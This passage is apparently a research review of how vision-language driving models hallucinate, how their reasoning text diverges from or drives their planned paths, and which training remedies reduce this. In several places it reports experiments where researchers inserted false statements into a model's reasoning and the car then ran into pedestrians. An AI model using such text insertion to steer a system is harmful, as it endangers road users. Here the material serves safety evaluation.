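A planner that doesn't use its reasoning text can drive toward the barriers in the half-closed lane even when the reasoning is sound. ORION sped up when the inserted text was an instruction to stop for a red light.

A planner that follows its text can instead act on a hallucination such as the green arrow. Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians after the researchers inserted a false statement that the road was clear. In a reconstruction of a real drive, Seo and Joa show an example with the model's own text. The trace called for a lane change that wasn't available in the scene, and the plan followed it, departing from the human driver's path.

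Tying a model's path more closely to its written reasoning makes the path less likely to ignore the reasoning but more likely to follow it when it is wrong, unless the reasoning also becomes more accurate. A single model can have both problems. Alpamayo 1.5 kept roughly the same path after its own reasoning changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", yet it drove into a pedestrian when the reasoning was wrong.

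The second risk may be greatest where the images are least clear. In *VLADriveBench*, false text overrode the images for a pedestrian but not for a car that filled the lane. Models also miss small and distant objects most often. If the same holds on real roads, the text will influence the path most when it is most likely to be wrong.

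## Evidence from simulated and real roads on unsafe behavior

A false statement in a reasoning trace is harmless unless it changes the planned trajectory and the car follows it. Each kind of error could plausibly affect how the car moves, but in each case there is a point where something else in the car could intervene.

| Error | What the car may do | What could stop it | Where that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
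| Invented obstacle | Brake for nothing in front of a following car | Lidar or radar that finds nothing there, or a later frame | A collision check will usually accept a stop |
| Omitted pedestrian | Drive on, with no stated reason to yield | Lidar, radar, or a check for paths that cross a person's | A parked van can hide the person from every sensor |
| Red light reported as green | Enter cross traffic | A separate traffic-light detector, or a later frame | Lidar and radar can't read the color |
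| Invented lane | Hit a curb or meet an oncoming car | A detailed map, or lidar that detects the curb | At roadworks the map may be out of date |

A model can plan a path into the barriers even when its reasoning contains no false statement, so only a check on the path itself can prevent the impact. In the hand-labeled Alpamayo plans, about a quarter of the paths that did not match the model's reasoning were unsafe.

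Extra sensors help least with traffic lights. Waymo relies on cameras for the colors of lights, lidar for shape and radar for speed, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The only extra sensor that could correct the hallucinated green arrow is therefore another camera.

In *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo 1.5's hallucination rate on the approach to a red light fell from 11.1 percent far away to 3.9 percent close up. With a pedestrian in the lane, it fell only from 19.4 to 17.0 percent. These are rates at each distance and don't follow a single error over time, but they suggest that later, closer frames don't always correct a hallucination. The same model got stuck on an empty simulated street while its traces described speed bumps.

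Sensor errors can also cause needless braking. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), a reflective board caused a simulated car's lidar to detect a vehicle that wasn't there, and the driving software stopped the car. With the reflection switched off, the car drove on. No language model was involved, so needless braking alone does not show that a language model made an error.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) provides the best evidence on false lanes. The researchers put patterns that resemble lane markings in front of LMDrive, a language-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. The attack success rate was 77.5 percent with the patterns and 11.25 percent without them, and a rail pattern caused a collision. The researchers selected the eight cases, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary roads. The success rate is based on where the car went,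 so it doesn't show whether LMDrive ever described a false lane in words.

### Illustration: one second of needless braking

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its model hallucinates an object. The car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, then the object disappears from the trace and the car stays at 9 m/s. The driver behind continues at 15 m/s for 1.5 seconds before reacting.

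In that time the front car covers 12 metres while braking and 4.5 metres afterwards, or 16.5 metres in total. The follower covers 22.5 metres, so the gap has shrunk by 6 metres and the follower is still approaching at 6 m/s. To avoid contact, it has to lose those 6 m/s within the remaining gap:

braking needed = (closing speed)² / (2 × remaining gap)

| | Initial gap 7.5 m | Initial gap 22.5 m |
|---|---|---|
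| Following time at 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Gap when the follower starts braking | 1.5 m | 16.5 m |
| Braking needed | 12 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |

Few cars can brake at 12 m/s², even on dry asphalt. Braking hard at 8 m/s², the close follower would still hit the front car at a relative speed of about 3.5 m/s. The other follower needs only light braking.

The result is sensitive to the reaction time. *MirrorGuard* uses 1.75 seconds for its simulated follower, and with that delay the 7.5-metre gap closes before the follower starts braking. The result is even more sensitive to how long the hallucination lasts. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, a follower who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs the entire 22.5 metres.

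### DriveHierarchy: from questions to driving

*DriveHierarchy* (September 2026) is a benchmark that tests 15 open VLMs on questions about road scenes and then on driving in simulation. The 14,000 questions cover 31,945 frames from existing datasets and are divided into three levels. At the lowest level, a model identifies objects and their state and distance in one image. At the middle level, it combines several cameras or several seconds of video. At the highest level, it predicts what another road user will do and puts shuffled images in order.

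The driving test has 100 scenarios of ten types, including pedestrian crossings, obstacles, turns and roundabouts. Four times a second, the model receives a front view, an overhead view of the route and a text with its speed and the next route points. It replies with a steering value and a target speed. The score is a product:

driving score = route completed (0 to 100) × safety (0 to 1) × efficiency (0 to 1)

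Hitting a pedestrian sets the safety term to zero. Hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.2, and hitting a fixed object by 0.3. A car that completes 60 percent of its route without fault and then hits a parked car scores 60 × 0.2 = 12.

| Model | All questions | State of an object | What others will do | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.5 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 9.4 |
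| MiniCPM-V 4.5 9B | 45.5 | 45.7 | 55.0 | 5.4 |
| ReasonDrive 7B | 43.1 | 45.1 | 78.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 49.6 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3 78B | 46.9 | 53.7 | 61.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.3 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 0.7 |
| DA-DriveLM 4B | 38.3 | 61.0 | 52.7 | 0.02 |

All 15 models drove very badly. Only two, DA-DriveLM and ReasonDrive, had special training for driving. DA-DriveLM was the best at identifying an object's state but the worst at driving. ReasonDrive was by far the best at predicting what other road users would do but ranked only fourth at driving.

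Across all 15 models, driving scores correlated at 0.66 with scores on the lowest level of questions, 0.60 with the middle level and 0.42 with the highest. The researchers conclude that perception is still the main bottleneck and that the reasoning questions predict driving less well. With only 15 models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The highest level is also a poor measure of reasoning, because the models scored between 44 and 50 on it, no better than the average of 50 that the paper's formula gives for a random order of images.

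Some failures may have little to do with how well a model understands the scene. Every model scored below 1 out of 100 on the turning scenarios. The software that connects the models to the car limits each steering change to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, so at four updates a second, steering from straight ahead to full lock takes more than two seconds. A model that recognizes the turn late, or has never had to express steering as a number, may leave the road even if it understands the scene.

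DriveHierarchy's published results do not identify cases in which a model understood the scene correctly and still drove unsafely, such as by hitting a pedestrian it had noticed. The questions and the driving tests use different scenes, and the driving prompt requires models to output their decision without explanation. The evaluation software logs collisions and other events, but the published driving results include only the combined scores.

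A training experiment gives some evidence of a link between answering questions about roads and driving. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL 8B on the questions it was worst at, with no driving practice, and its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0. Training on only the distance and location questions, only the memory questions, or only the prediction questions gave scores between 4.6 and 5.2. The similar gains from different types of questions suggest that part of the benefit came from something they share, perhaps practice in giving short, exact answers about roads. Each score comes from a single run.

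### Collisions and reasoning in the same simulation

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, come closer to combining the two kinds of record. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim behind a vehicle from the original recording and made that vehicle stop. In 24 scenes, the car Alpamayo was driving had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed by about 2 m/s compared with an unaltered run, but still made contact in 13 of the 24. It made no contact when the vehicle ahead kept driving.

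In a second experiment, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the lane. Frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, although braking at 1.4 m/s² or less at the relevant moments would have been enough to avoid a collision. The model often crashed in these reconstructions even without an added hazard, so the collision rates can't be applied to real roads.

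In matched scenes from CARLA, a linear probe could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal values whether an obstacle was present, so the model had the information it needed. The planner could also brake, since collisions in the 24 scenes fell to zero when the researchers steered it with the obstacle's exact position. But the planned speed depended mostly on the car's recent speed.

The written reasoning had little effect on braking, a mismatch that could clearly lead to a crash. Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped car 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

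However, when the stopped car faced along the lane, as stopped cars usually do, only 10.4 percent of traces called for a stop. Some of the others may have called for slowing or keeping a distance, but in many cases the reasoning may have been inadequate as well as the path. Cercola and colleagues report that traces often name the obstacle, but they don't give the number of collisions in which the trace also called for braking, so the 13 collisions can't be divided into those with inadequate reasoning and those in which the path didn't follow adequate reasoning.

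They found a similar pattern in Senna, which states its driving decision in words. It chose to slow or stop in 12 percent of cases with a stopped vehicle ahead, the same rate as without one, even though it often described the vehicle.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the same braking failure in driving networks that produce no text. They keep their current speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI trained its own small network to avoid this shortcut, and it outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, also without producing text. Part of what looks like a failure to act on reasoning may therefore be an old problem of imitation learning.

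Other studies measure collisions well but don't examine the text the models generate. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, simulated pedestrians stepping out from behind a vehicle. AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 35.6 percent of 163 runs and RecogDrive in 43.6 percent. Each scene also had a twin without the pedestrian, which makes phantom braking measurable. In single plans for these twin scenes, both models braked excessively in at most 0.1 percent of cases.

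In the same study, RecogDrive controlled the speed of a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The car passed the dummy safely in one of five trials, and in four of five after the model had extra training on simulated scenes. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Luo and colleagues scored the car's behavior, not the model's written reasoning. The pedestrians in the simulated scenes became visible only one to two seconds before a possible impact, so their absence from a reasoning trace written earlier would not be an error.

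*Senna-2* (2026) measures how often decisions match plans and how often the car causes a collision, but it does so on separate data. Comparing the two rates therefore can't show whether the collisions happened when decisions and plans didn't match.

### Language models in cars on public roads

Waymo's driverless cars use a VLM, which the company describes as a source of high-level "hints" in unfamiliar situations, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash site. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgment to work alone. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the cars also have a faster module that fuses the sensor data and handles moments such as an object appearing from behind a parked car.

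In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the VLM and the sensor module both feed a decoder that generates the trajectory, so "advises" only roughly describes the VLM's role. The VLM can change the path, but it doesn't steer the car by itself. In the company's example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists rationales and text tokens along with internal vectors, but this doesn't establish that written reasoning influences the driving.

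A separate layer in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This could catch a path that runs a red light, but it would probably accept a detour around a hallucinated fire, since the detour is legal and hits nothing. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the 2025 post also describes the decoder that generates the trajectory as producing signals for validating it. An error in the decoder's input might therefore affect both the trajectory and its validation. Waymo's own descriptions give no figures for how often the VLM is wrong or the check overrules a path.

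The evidence on other companies is less specific. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. A network that turns sensor data directly into steering could fit that description without producing any language, so the description doesn't show whether a language model controls these cars. In the same article, Waymo's head of onboard software warns that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. He was arguing against competitors' designs, not describing a crash.

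Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn an image into a trajectory on a car's computer, which is fast enough to control a car. But NVIDIA presents it as a foundation for developers, and its release is not evidence that any car on public roads is using it.

### What crash reports describe

In May 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Avride's automated driving system after 16 crashes. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and struck objects that partly blocked their lane, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. The recall record lists the faulty versions and the behavior they could cause, such as merging without yielding.

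The model in the half-closed lane example might hit an object partly blocking its lane. But a description of such a collision doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the object, misjudged its width or planned badly around it, or whether it used a language model.

Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA is also investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the same outward failure in simulation, but *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* describes openpilot as based on conventional lane-detection models.

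*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers fatal crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly switched on, and federal records whose redactions limit what the public can learn. These accounts don't give grounds for attributing any of the crashes to a scene hallucination, a logical slip or a reasoning-action mismatch, because a record that a system was engaged doesn't identify what went wrong inside it.

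### A proposal for qualifying VLMs before they go into cars

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* proposes testing a VLM against human labels before installation and monitoring it while the car drives. It argues that existing automotive safety standards give little concrete guidance on such models, and that its results could help document compliance with the EU's AI Act.

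In the trial, two people labeled the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston. Three VLMs then had to list the same kinds of object, and software compared the lists:

error rate = (added objects + missing objects) / all objects in either list

Suppose an image shows two cars and a red light, and the model lists one car and a green light. The model has added one object, the green light, and missed two, a car and the red light. The image and the list together contain four distinct objects, so the error rate is 3/4.

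| Model | Perfect lists | Added objects | Missing objects | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 | 41.0% |

The paper calls all of these errors hallucinations, but 93 percent of GPT-4o's were omissions. GPT-4.5-preview had a better overall rate but invented more objects than GPT-4o, so an engineer worried about needless braking might prefer GPT-4o.

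The monitoring stage rejected most correct answers. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four answers supported the first. It accepted only 62 of 1,000 answers, 57 of them correct, and rejected 633 correct ones. By this count, 690 of LLaVA's answers were correct, compared with 78 perfect lists in the main test, so "correct" apparently has a different meaning in the two stages. The models took about six seconds per response, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 90 metres.

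The comparison with human labels is a sensible minimum requirement because it is repeatable and doesn't use a second fallible model for scoring. But it has no pass mark, and the trial didn't include night or bad weather. It also tests only lists of objects, not reasoning or paths.

### What incident data would have to record

A crash count can't provide an error rate, because most errors probably cause no crash and many crashes have other causes. To calculate how often a driving model makes one of these errors on real roads, investigators would need:

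- the model and software version, and whether the language model was running and could affect the path;
- camera images and other sensor data from several seconds before the event until after it;
- every reasoning trace and planned path in that period, with times, including paths that a safety check rejected;
- what the car actually did, and whether a person or another system intervened;
- a judgment of what was really on the road, made by people who haven't read the trace;
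- the distance driven with the model active, broken down by type of scene.

They would also need a random sample of uneventful driving. If reviewers checked 10,000 randomly chosen kilometres and confirmed two hallucinated obstacles, the estimated rate would be 200 per million kilometres, though with only two cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 720. The records should include needless braking even when there is no collision, because the error can go unnoticed if the vehicle behind is far enough back.

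To establish that an error caused a crash, investigators would also have to rerun the model on the recorded inputs with the false statement corrected, as in the trace-editing experiments, and see whether the path changes. This requires the car to save the random seed and the exact inputs to the planner as well.

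## Experiments on reducing the errors

Remedies for these errors target different steps. Caption selection addresses the step from images to text. Consistency monitors, such as those of Yu and colleagues, check the step from text to path while the car drives, and Wagner and colleagues' motion model replaces the planner in that step. The remedies below change the model's training, its training data or the way it plans. Several of them make the text and the path agree without checking either against the images, so their usefulness depends largely on what happens when the model has misread the road.

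### Rewarding agreement between text and path

*Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning in which the model produces several reasoning traces for each scene, each with a driving path. Software converts each path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and uses fixed rules to extract the intended maneuver from the trace. The output gets a reward of 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the rules can't interpret the trace. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that score above the average for their scene.

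The rules don't use the images. At the half-closed lane, where the light is red, they would score four possible outputs like this:

| Trace | Path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and move left around the barriers | Straight on at the same speed | 0 |
| Slow and move left around the barriers | Slows and moves left | 1 |
| Keep lane and speed | Straight on at the same speed | 1 |
| Keep lane and speed, the arrow is green | Straight on at the same speed | 1 |

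Training on this reward alone would reinforce the last three outputs equally. A model that starts with the first output can earn the reward by correcting its path, or by replacing a sound sentence with a worse one that fits the path it would have planned anyway.

NVIDIA combined this reward with two others. For one, a large reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference trace and the latest camera images, so "keep lane and speed" should get a low grade at the barriers. The other penalizes the path for distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. NVIDIA tested the combinations on a version with 0.5 billion parameters.

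| Training | Path error (ADE) | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but lowered its agreement with the paths, probably because the text changed and the paths didn't change to match. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. The model doesn't seem to have achieved this by writing worse text, since the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5 and the paths moved closer to the human driver's. But the grade came from the same kind of critic used in training, so it may overstate the improvement.

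The agreement reward didn't make the paths safer. Close encounters with other road users rose slightly when NVIDIA added it, and clearly fell only when NVIDIA also added the safety reward, which penalizes collisions directly. NVIDIA didn't test the safety reward without the agreement reward, so the table doesn't show whether the agreement reward contributed to that drop.

The protection against hallucination depends on the quality of the reference traces. AI models wrote most of the traces, and these models had access to the next six seconds of driving when they identified the driver's decision. NVIDIA instructed them to take the causes only from the two seconds before the decision, which should limit invented reasons but can't rule them out.

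The rewards don't slow planning while the car is driving, but generating the reasoning text does. On NVIDIA's test hardware, each plan took 99 milliseconds with a 40-token reasoning trace and 29 milliseconds without one. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

Alpamayo 1.5 still produced mismatches after this kind of training, as seen in the hand-checked collection and the test of stated directions by Manalu and colleagues.

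### A learned judge for each step

Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between the stated action and the path is too weak a goal. In their comparison of Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, described earlier, sideways positioning often improved even when the explanations didn't. Where the earlier and later explanations were similar, speed improved about as much when the explanation didn't fit the scene as when it did. The comparison can't show what caused a path to improve, but it gives a reason to reward the steps of the reasoning separately.

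Their judge, Pinocchio, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters that checks five links:

1. from the images to the scene description,
2. from the description to the justification,
3. from the justification to the stated action,
4. from the stated action to the path,
5. from the justification to the path.

The last check covers cases in which the path carries out the stated action but doesn't fit the reason given for it.

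For each link, Pinocchio estimates the probability *c* that the two parts are consistent. The training reward combines this with the path error and a small reward for keeping to the required format:

reward = −ADE + log *c*₁ + log *c*₂ + log *c*₃ + log *c*₄ + log *c*₅ + format reward

If all five links have a probability of 0.9, their logarithms add up to about −0.5. If one link drops to 0.1, the sum falls to about −2.7, so a single broken link carries the same penalty as 2.2 metres of path error.

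Foutter and colleagues trained a planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared it with versions trained on other rewards, including one for reasoning that resembles an expert's reasoning trace, much like Alpamayo's reasoning reward.

| Reward | Path error (ADE) | Description fits images | Path carries out stated action | Overall consistency |
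|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Training with Pinocchio gave the best agreement between text and path, but path error was about 0.15 metres higher than with training on path accuracy alone. Training on similarity to expert reasoning reduced hallucination more, although nearly a quarter of the descriptions still didn't fit the images. Pinocchio is weakest at judging the first two links, with balanced accuracies of 0.81 and 0.78, and this weakness probably carried over into the planner.

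Because Pinocchio takes the images as input, it can penalize an invented green arrow even when the rest of the trace and the path are consistent with that arrow. If Pinocchio also misreads the light, it will reward the whole chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied Pinocchio's training labels and also graded the results, so the comparison may favor Pinocchio. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human labelers in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the link.

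The researchers also used an image model to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. With Pinocchio's training, the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately, and for the same reason, in five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this difference of two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. Considered alone, the paths responded appropriately in 31.8 percent of scenes, so the planner often reacted suitably without a matching explanation. All of these tests were open-loop.

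### Reasons recorded from the planner itself

A teacher model that has to explain a path it didn't choose can invent reasons, which then end up in the training data. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by recording the reasons from the program that chose the path. They run three rule-based planners in simulation. One keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third generates several candidate paths, removes the unsafe ones and scores the rest.

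For each type of scene, the researchers select the planner that drives it best. They record which constraints applied, which maneuvers the planner evaluated and why it rejected some of them, then convert this record into text with four parts: scene, constraint, candidates and decision. They train a 4-billion-parameter VLM to generate this text and then the path. At the half-closed lane, the record would show that the car moved left because the barriers ruled out the straight path.

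The dataset contains 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios, with separate scenarios for training and testing. All versions of the model learned from the same paths.

| Text in training | ADE over 3 s, three cameras | Missed paths | ADE over 3 s, eight cameras | Missed paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise reasons | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed reasons | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

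A path counts as missed if its error exceeds a fixed threshold. The reasons clearly helped the model imitate the planners, and the concise version gave most of the gain with less text. However, the scores measure distance from the planner's path, so a model that copied a planner's mistake would score well. They also don't show whether the model used the reasons it wrote when it planned. The planners in *TacitVLA* benefited from learning to write reasons even when they couldn't read them.

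Gao and colleagues describe the text as coupled to the path "by construction". This is true of the training examples, because one planner run produced both, but the trained model has to generate both from images. If it fails to detect the barriers, it can generate a well-formed decision record for an empty lane and a path to match.

The method could teach the model some hallucinations. A rule-based planner in a simulator can react to the recorded position of a car that a parked van hides from the cameras. The training text would then mention a car that isn't in the images, and the model would learn to do the same. Deleting objects hidden from the cameras from the simulator's record would prevent this.

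### Turning the decision into a commitment

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) links the text to the planned path inside the model. The language part must choose one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and give a number, such as "slow down to 4 m/s". A lookup turns the decision and number into a code, which the planner receives along with its own representation of the scene.

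A planner that is given the code can learn to ignore it. Ordinary recordings contain one decision and one path for each scene, so the planner can predict the path from the images alone and never learns how a different decision would change the path. Zhang and colleagues therefore created alternative paths by changing the speed along the recorded route. The same images then come with up to four target paths, and only the decision determines which is correct. They left out alternatives that would cause a collision or break one of their traffic rules.

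On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's planned path contradicted its stated speed decision in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 80.1 percent for MindDrive, the model it extends. When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's path followed it at least 99 percent of the time, and MindDrive's did so about 30 percent of the time. Removing the alternative paths had the largest effect, raising contradictions from 2.0 to 25.0 percent in a separate comparison.

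The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4 percent of frames. The model makes a new plan at every step, so it can decide to stop, begin to slow down and then decide to accelerate before finishing the first plan. The car's overall motion can therefore match neither decision, even when each plan matches its own text.

Better agreement improved driving only modestly. On 220 simulated routes, Commit2Drive scored 78.5 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for MindDrive on the same hardware, but MindDrive's originally reported score was 78.0. The extra computation raised the time per step only from 246 to 260 milliseconds.

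The commitment covers only speed. A separate part of the model sets the path's direction by following the navigation command, so the method does not cover "move left" at the half-closed lane.

To reduce hallucination, the language part of the model receives short statements generated from the model's object and traffic-light detectors. If the detectors find a red light for the car's lane, the model can't choose to keep its speed or accelerate. If they miss the light, the model can still choose either option, and the planner will reliably carry out that wrong choice. If they detect a red light that isn't there, the car has to slow down or stop.

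Tests on ORION support relying on detectors for some facts. Its detectors correctly judged whether there was an imminent collision hazard in 95.5 percent of cases, compared with 87.0 percent for its language part. For red lights, the two were almost equally accurate, at 95.7 and 95.5 percent, so the detectors would offer little protection against the hallucinated green arrow.

### Revising an action before planning

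*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the decision itself. The model first writes a sequence of actions for the next 6.4 seconds, such as accelerating and then keeping its speed. It can then reason about what would happen if it followed them, write a correction and plan a path from the revised actions. In the paper's example, "accelerate toward the intersection" becomes "decelerate early and yield".

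To find scenes where such a revision would help, the researchers had an earlier version of the model plan each scene twice, once from its own actions and once from the human driver's. They kept scenes where the human's actions gave a better path and the model's own path was off by more than half a metre. A larger model then explained why the earlier version's actions were worse. The training data included about 200,000 of these examples, along with ordinary ones that had no correction.

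In tests on NVIDIA's internal recordings, the method reduced path error by up to 17.6 percent compared with a model that produced only paths, and by 9 percent compared with one that wrote actions but never revised them. The size of the improvement in safety measures in these tests is unclear, because the abstract gives it as 20.5 percent and the introduction as 14.7 percent.

This remedy could catch a reasoning error, such as a decision to keep going after the model has correctly detected the barriers. It is less suited to catching a hallucination, because the same network examines the same images again. If the model missed the worker the first time, it may miss the worker again on review, and a hallucinated pedestrian could make it replace a good action with needless braking. The training explanations add another risk, because the larger model was given the driver's actions and had to justify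 preferring them.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary reasoning takes time and increases the risk of hallucination. Their model therefore learned to skip the revision in easy scenes and use it mostly in difficult ones. This reduces the average planning time, but planning takes longest in the difficult scenes, where a delay may matter most.

### Adjusting the influence of the text

Seo and Joa change how strongly the text affects the path without changing the text itself. Their method adds a small controller to Alpamayo 1.5. At each of the planner's refinement steps, the controller chooses the weight *w* described earlier, which is normally 1.

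To train the controller, the researchers relied on the planner always producing the same path from the same starting noise and weights. They could stop it at any step, try each weight, finish the path and measure its distance from the human driver's path. Small networks learned to predict these results from the planner's internal state. On the road, the controller uses only these predictions and has no access to the human's path.

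In the scene mentioned earlier, Alpamayo 1.5 followed its own text and planned a lane change that wasn't available. When the controller reduced the text's influence, the new plan stayed closer to the recorded route. In another scene, the text was reasonable but made the plan go too far ahead, and lowering the text's weight also helped.

The next table compares fixed weights with the controller. The Waymo score is higher for plans that resemble paths people rated well.

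| Weight on the text | Simulated scenes passed (of 300) | At-fault collisions | Waymo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 | 8.210 |
| 1 (normal) | 252 | 13 | 8.236 |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 7.973 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 | 8.303 |

Making the text more influential clearly lowered the Waymo score, and removing it gave the worst results in simulation. The controller did best in both, but its advantage over the normal setting, ten more passes and six fewer collisions, could again be due to chance. The car also received a new plan only every 2.5 seconds, so a bad plan could cause trouble for longer than in normal use.

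The controller has learned when following the text tends to lead away from what a human driver would do, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. If the planner has also misread the images, giving the text less weight won't help it detect the pedestrian it missed. In the lane-change scene, the safer path contradicts the text, so the method reduces the harm from a hallucination by creating a mismatch between the text and the path. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would flag this improvement as a fault.

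Choosing a weight requires two calculations at each refinement step, one with the text and one without it. In NVIDIA's timings for the first Alpamayo, refining the path took less than 9 of the 99 milliseconds, so roughly doubling that time may be acceptable.

### When forcing agreement makes driving worse

Forcing the path to follow the text helps only if the text is right more often than the path when the two disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared MindDrive's stated decision and its path with the human driver's speed. The decision and the path disagreed in 66.4 percent of recorded frames. In 71 percent of these conflicts only the decision was wrong, and in 13 percent only the path was. If the path had always followed the decision, it would have matched the human driver in 33 percent of all frames instead of 71 percent.

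Wagner and colleagues found that in eight of their ten models, the stated actions scored better than the paths. Coupling the two more closely might therefore help some models and harm others.

An additional *Commit2Drive* experiment measured both sides most clearly. It compared the full model with a loosely coupled version trained without the alternative paths. That version's path followed every forced decision in only 32.4 percent of frames. Each version received either the decision that matched the human driver's or the one the language part chose. The table shows how often the planned paths led to a collision within three seconds.

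| Version | Human driver's decision | Model's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Closely coupled | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Loosely coupled | 1.08% | 1.16% |

Close coupling cut collisions by more than half when the decisions were correct. When the model used its own decisions, which were sometimes wrong, the closely coupled version did slightly worse than the loosely coupled one. The loosely coupled version hardly benefited from correct decisions because decisions had little effect on its driving.

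The closely coupled version's collision rate is 0.15 points higher than the loosely coupled version's, but better decisions could lower it by up to 0.81 points (from 1.31 to 0.50), compared with up to 0.08 for the loosely coupled version. If both rates fall in proportion as the decisions improve, the closely coupled version would need roughly a fifth of the possible improvement, or 0.15 / (0.81 − 0.08), to match the loosely coupled one. The 0.15-point gap is uncertain because the loosely coupled version was trained only once and the decisions came from an earlier version of the language part.

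*VLADriveBench* also tested how text can help or harm driving, though not as a remedy. Inserted text got a stuck car moving in one experiment and led it to hit pedestrians in another. Seo and Joa measured the overall effect of strengthening or weakening the reasoning's influence on driving, but did not separate correct traces from hallucinated ones. The main results for *Alpamayo-R1*, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* and *Counterfactual VLA* also average over correct and hallucinated traces. Foutter and colleagues graded the text and the path without varying how strongly the text affected the path.

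The experiment on *Commit2Drive* doesn't isolate hallucinations either, since a model can choose the wrong speed after seeing everything correctly. In a more direct test, people would mark which of a model's traces contain a hallucination, and the model would plan each scene with weak, normal and strong influence from the trace. Comparing collisions between scenes with and without hallucinated traces would show how much safety a given remedy gains from correct traces and how much it loses to false ones.
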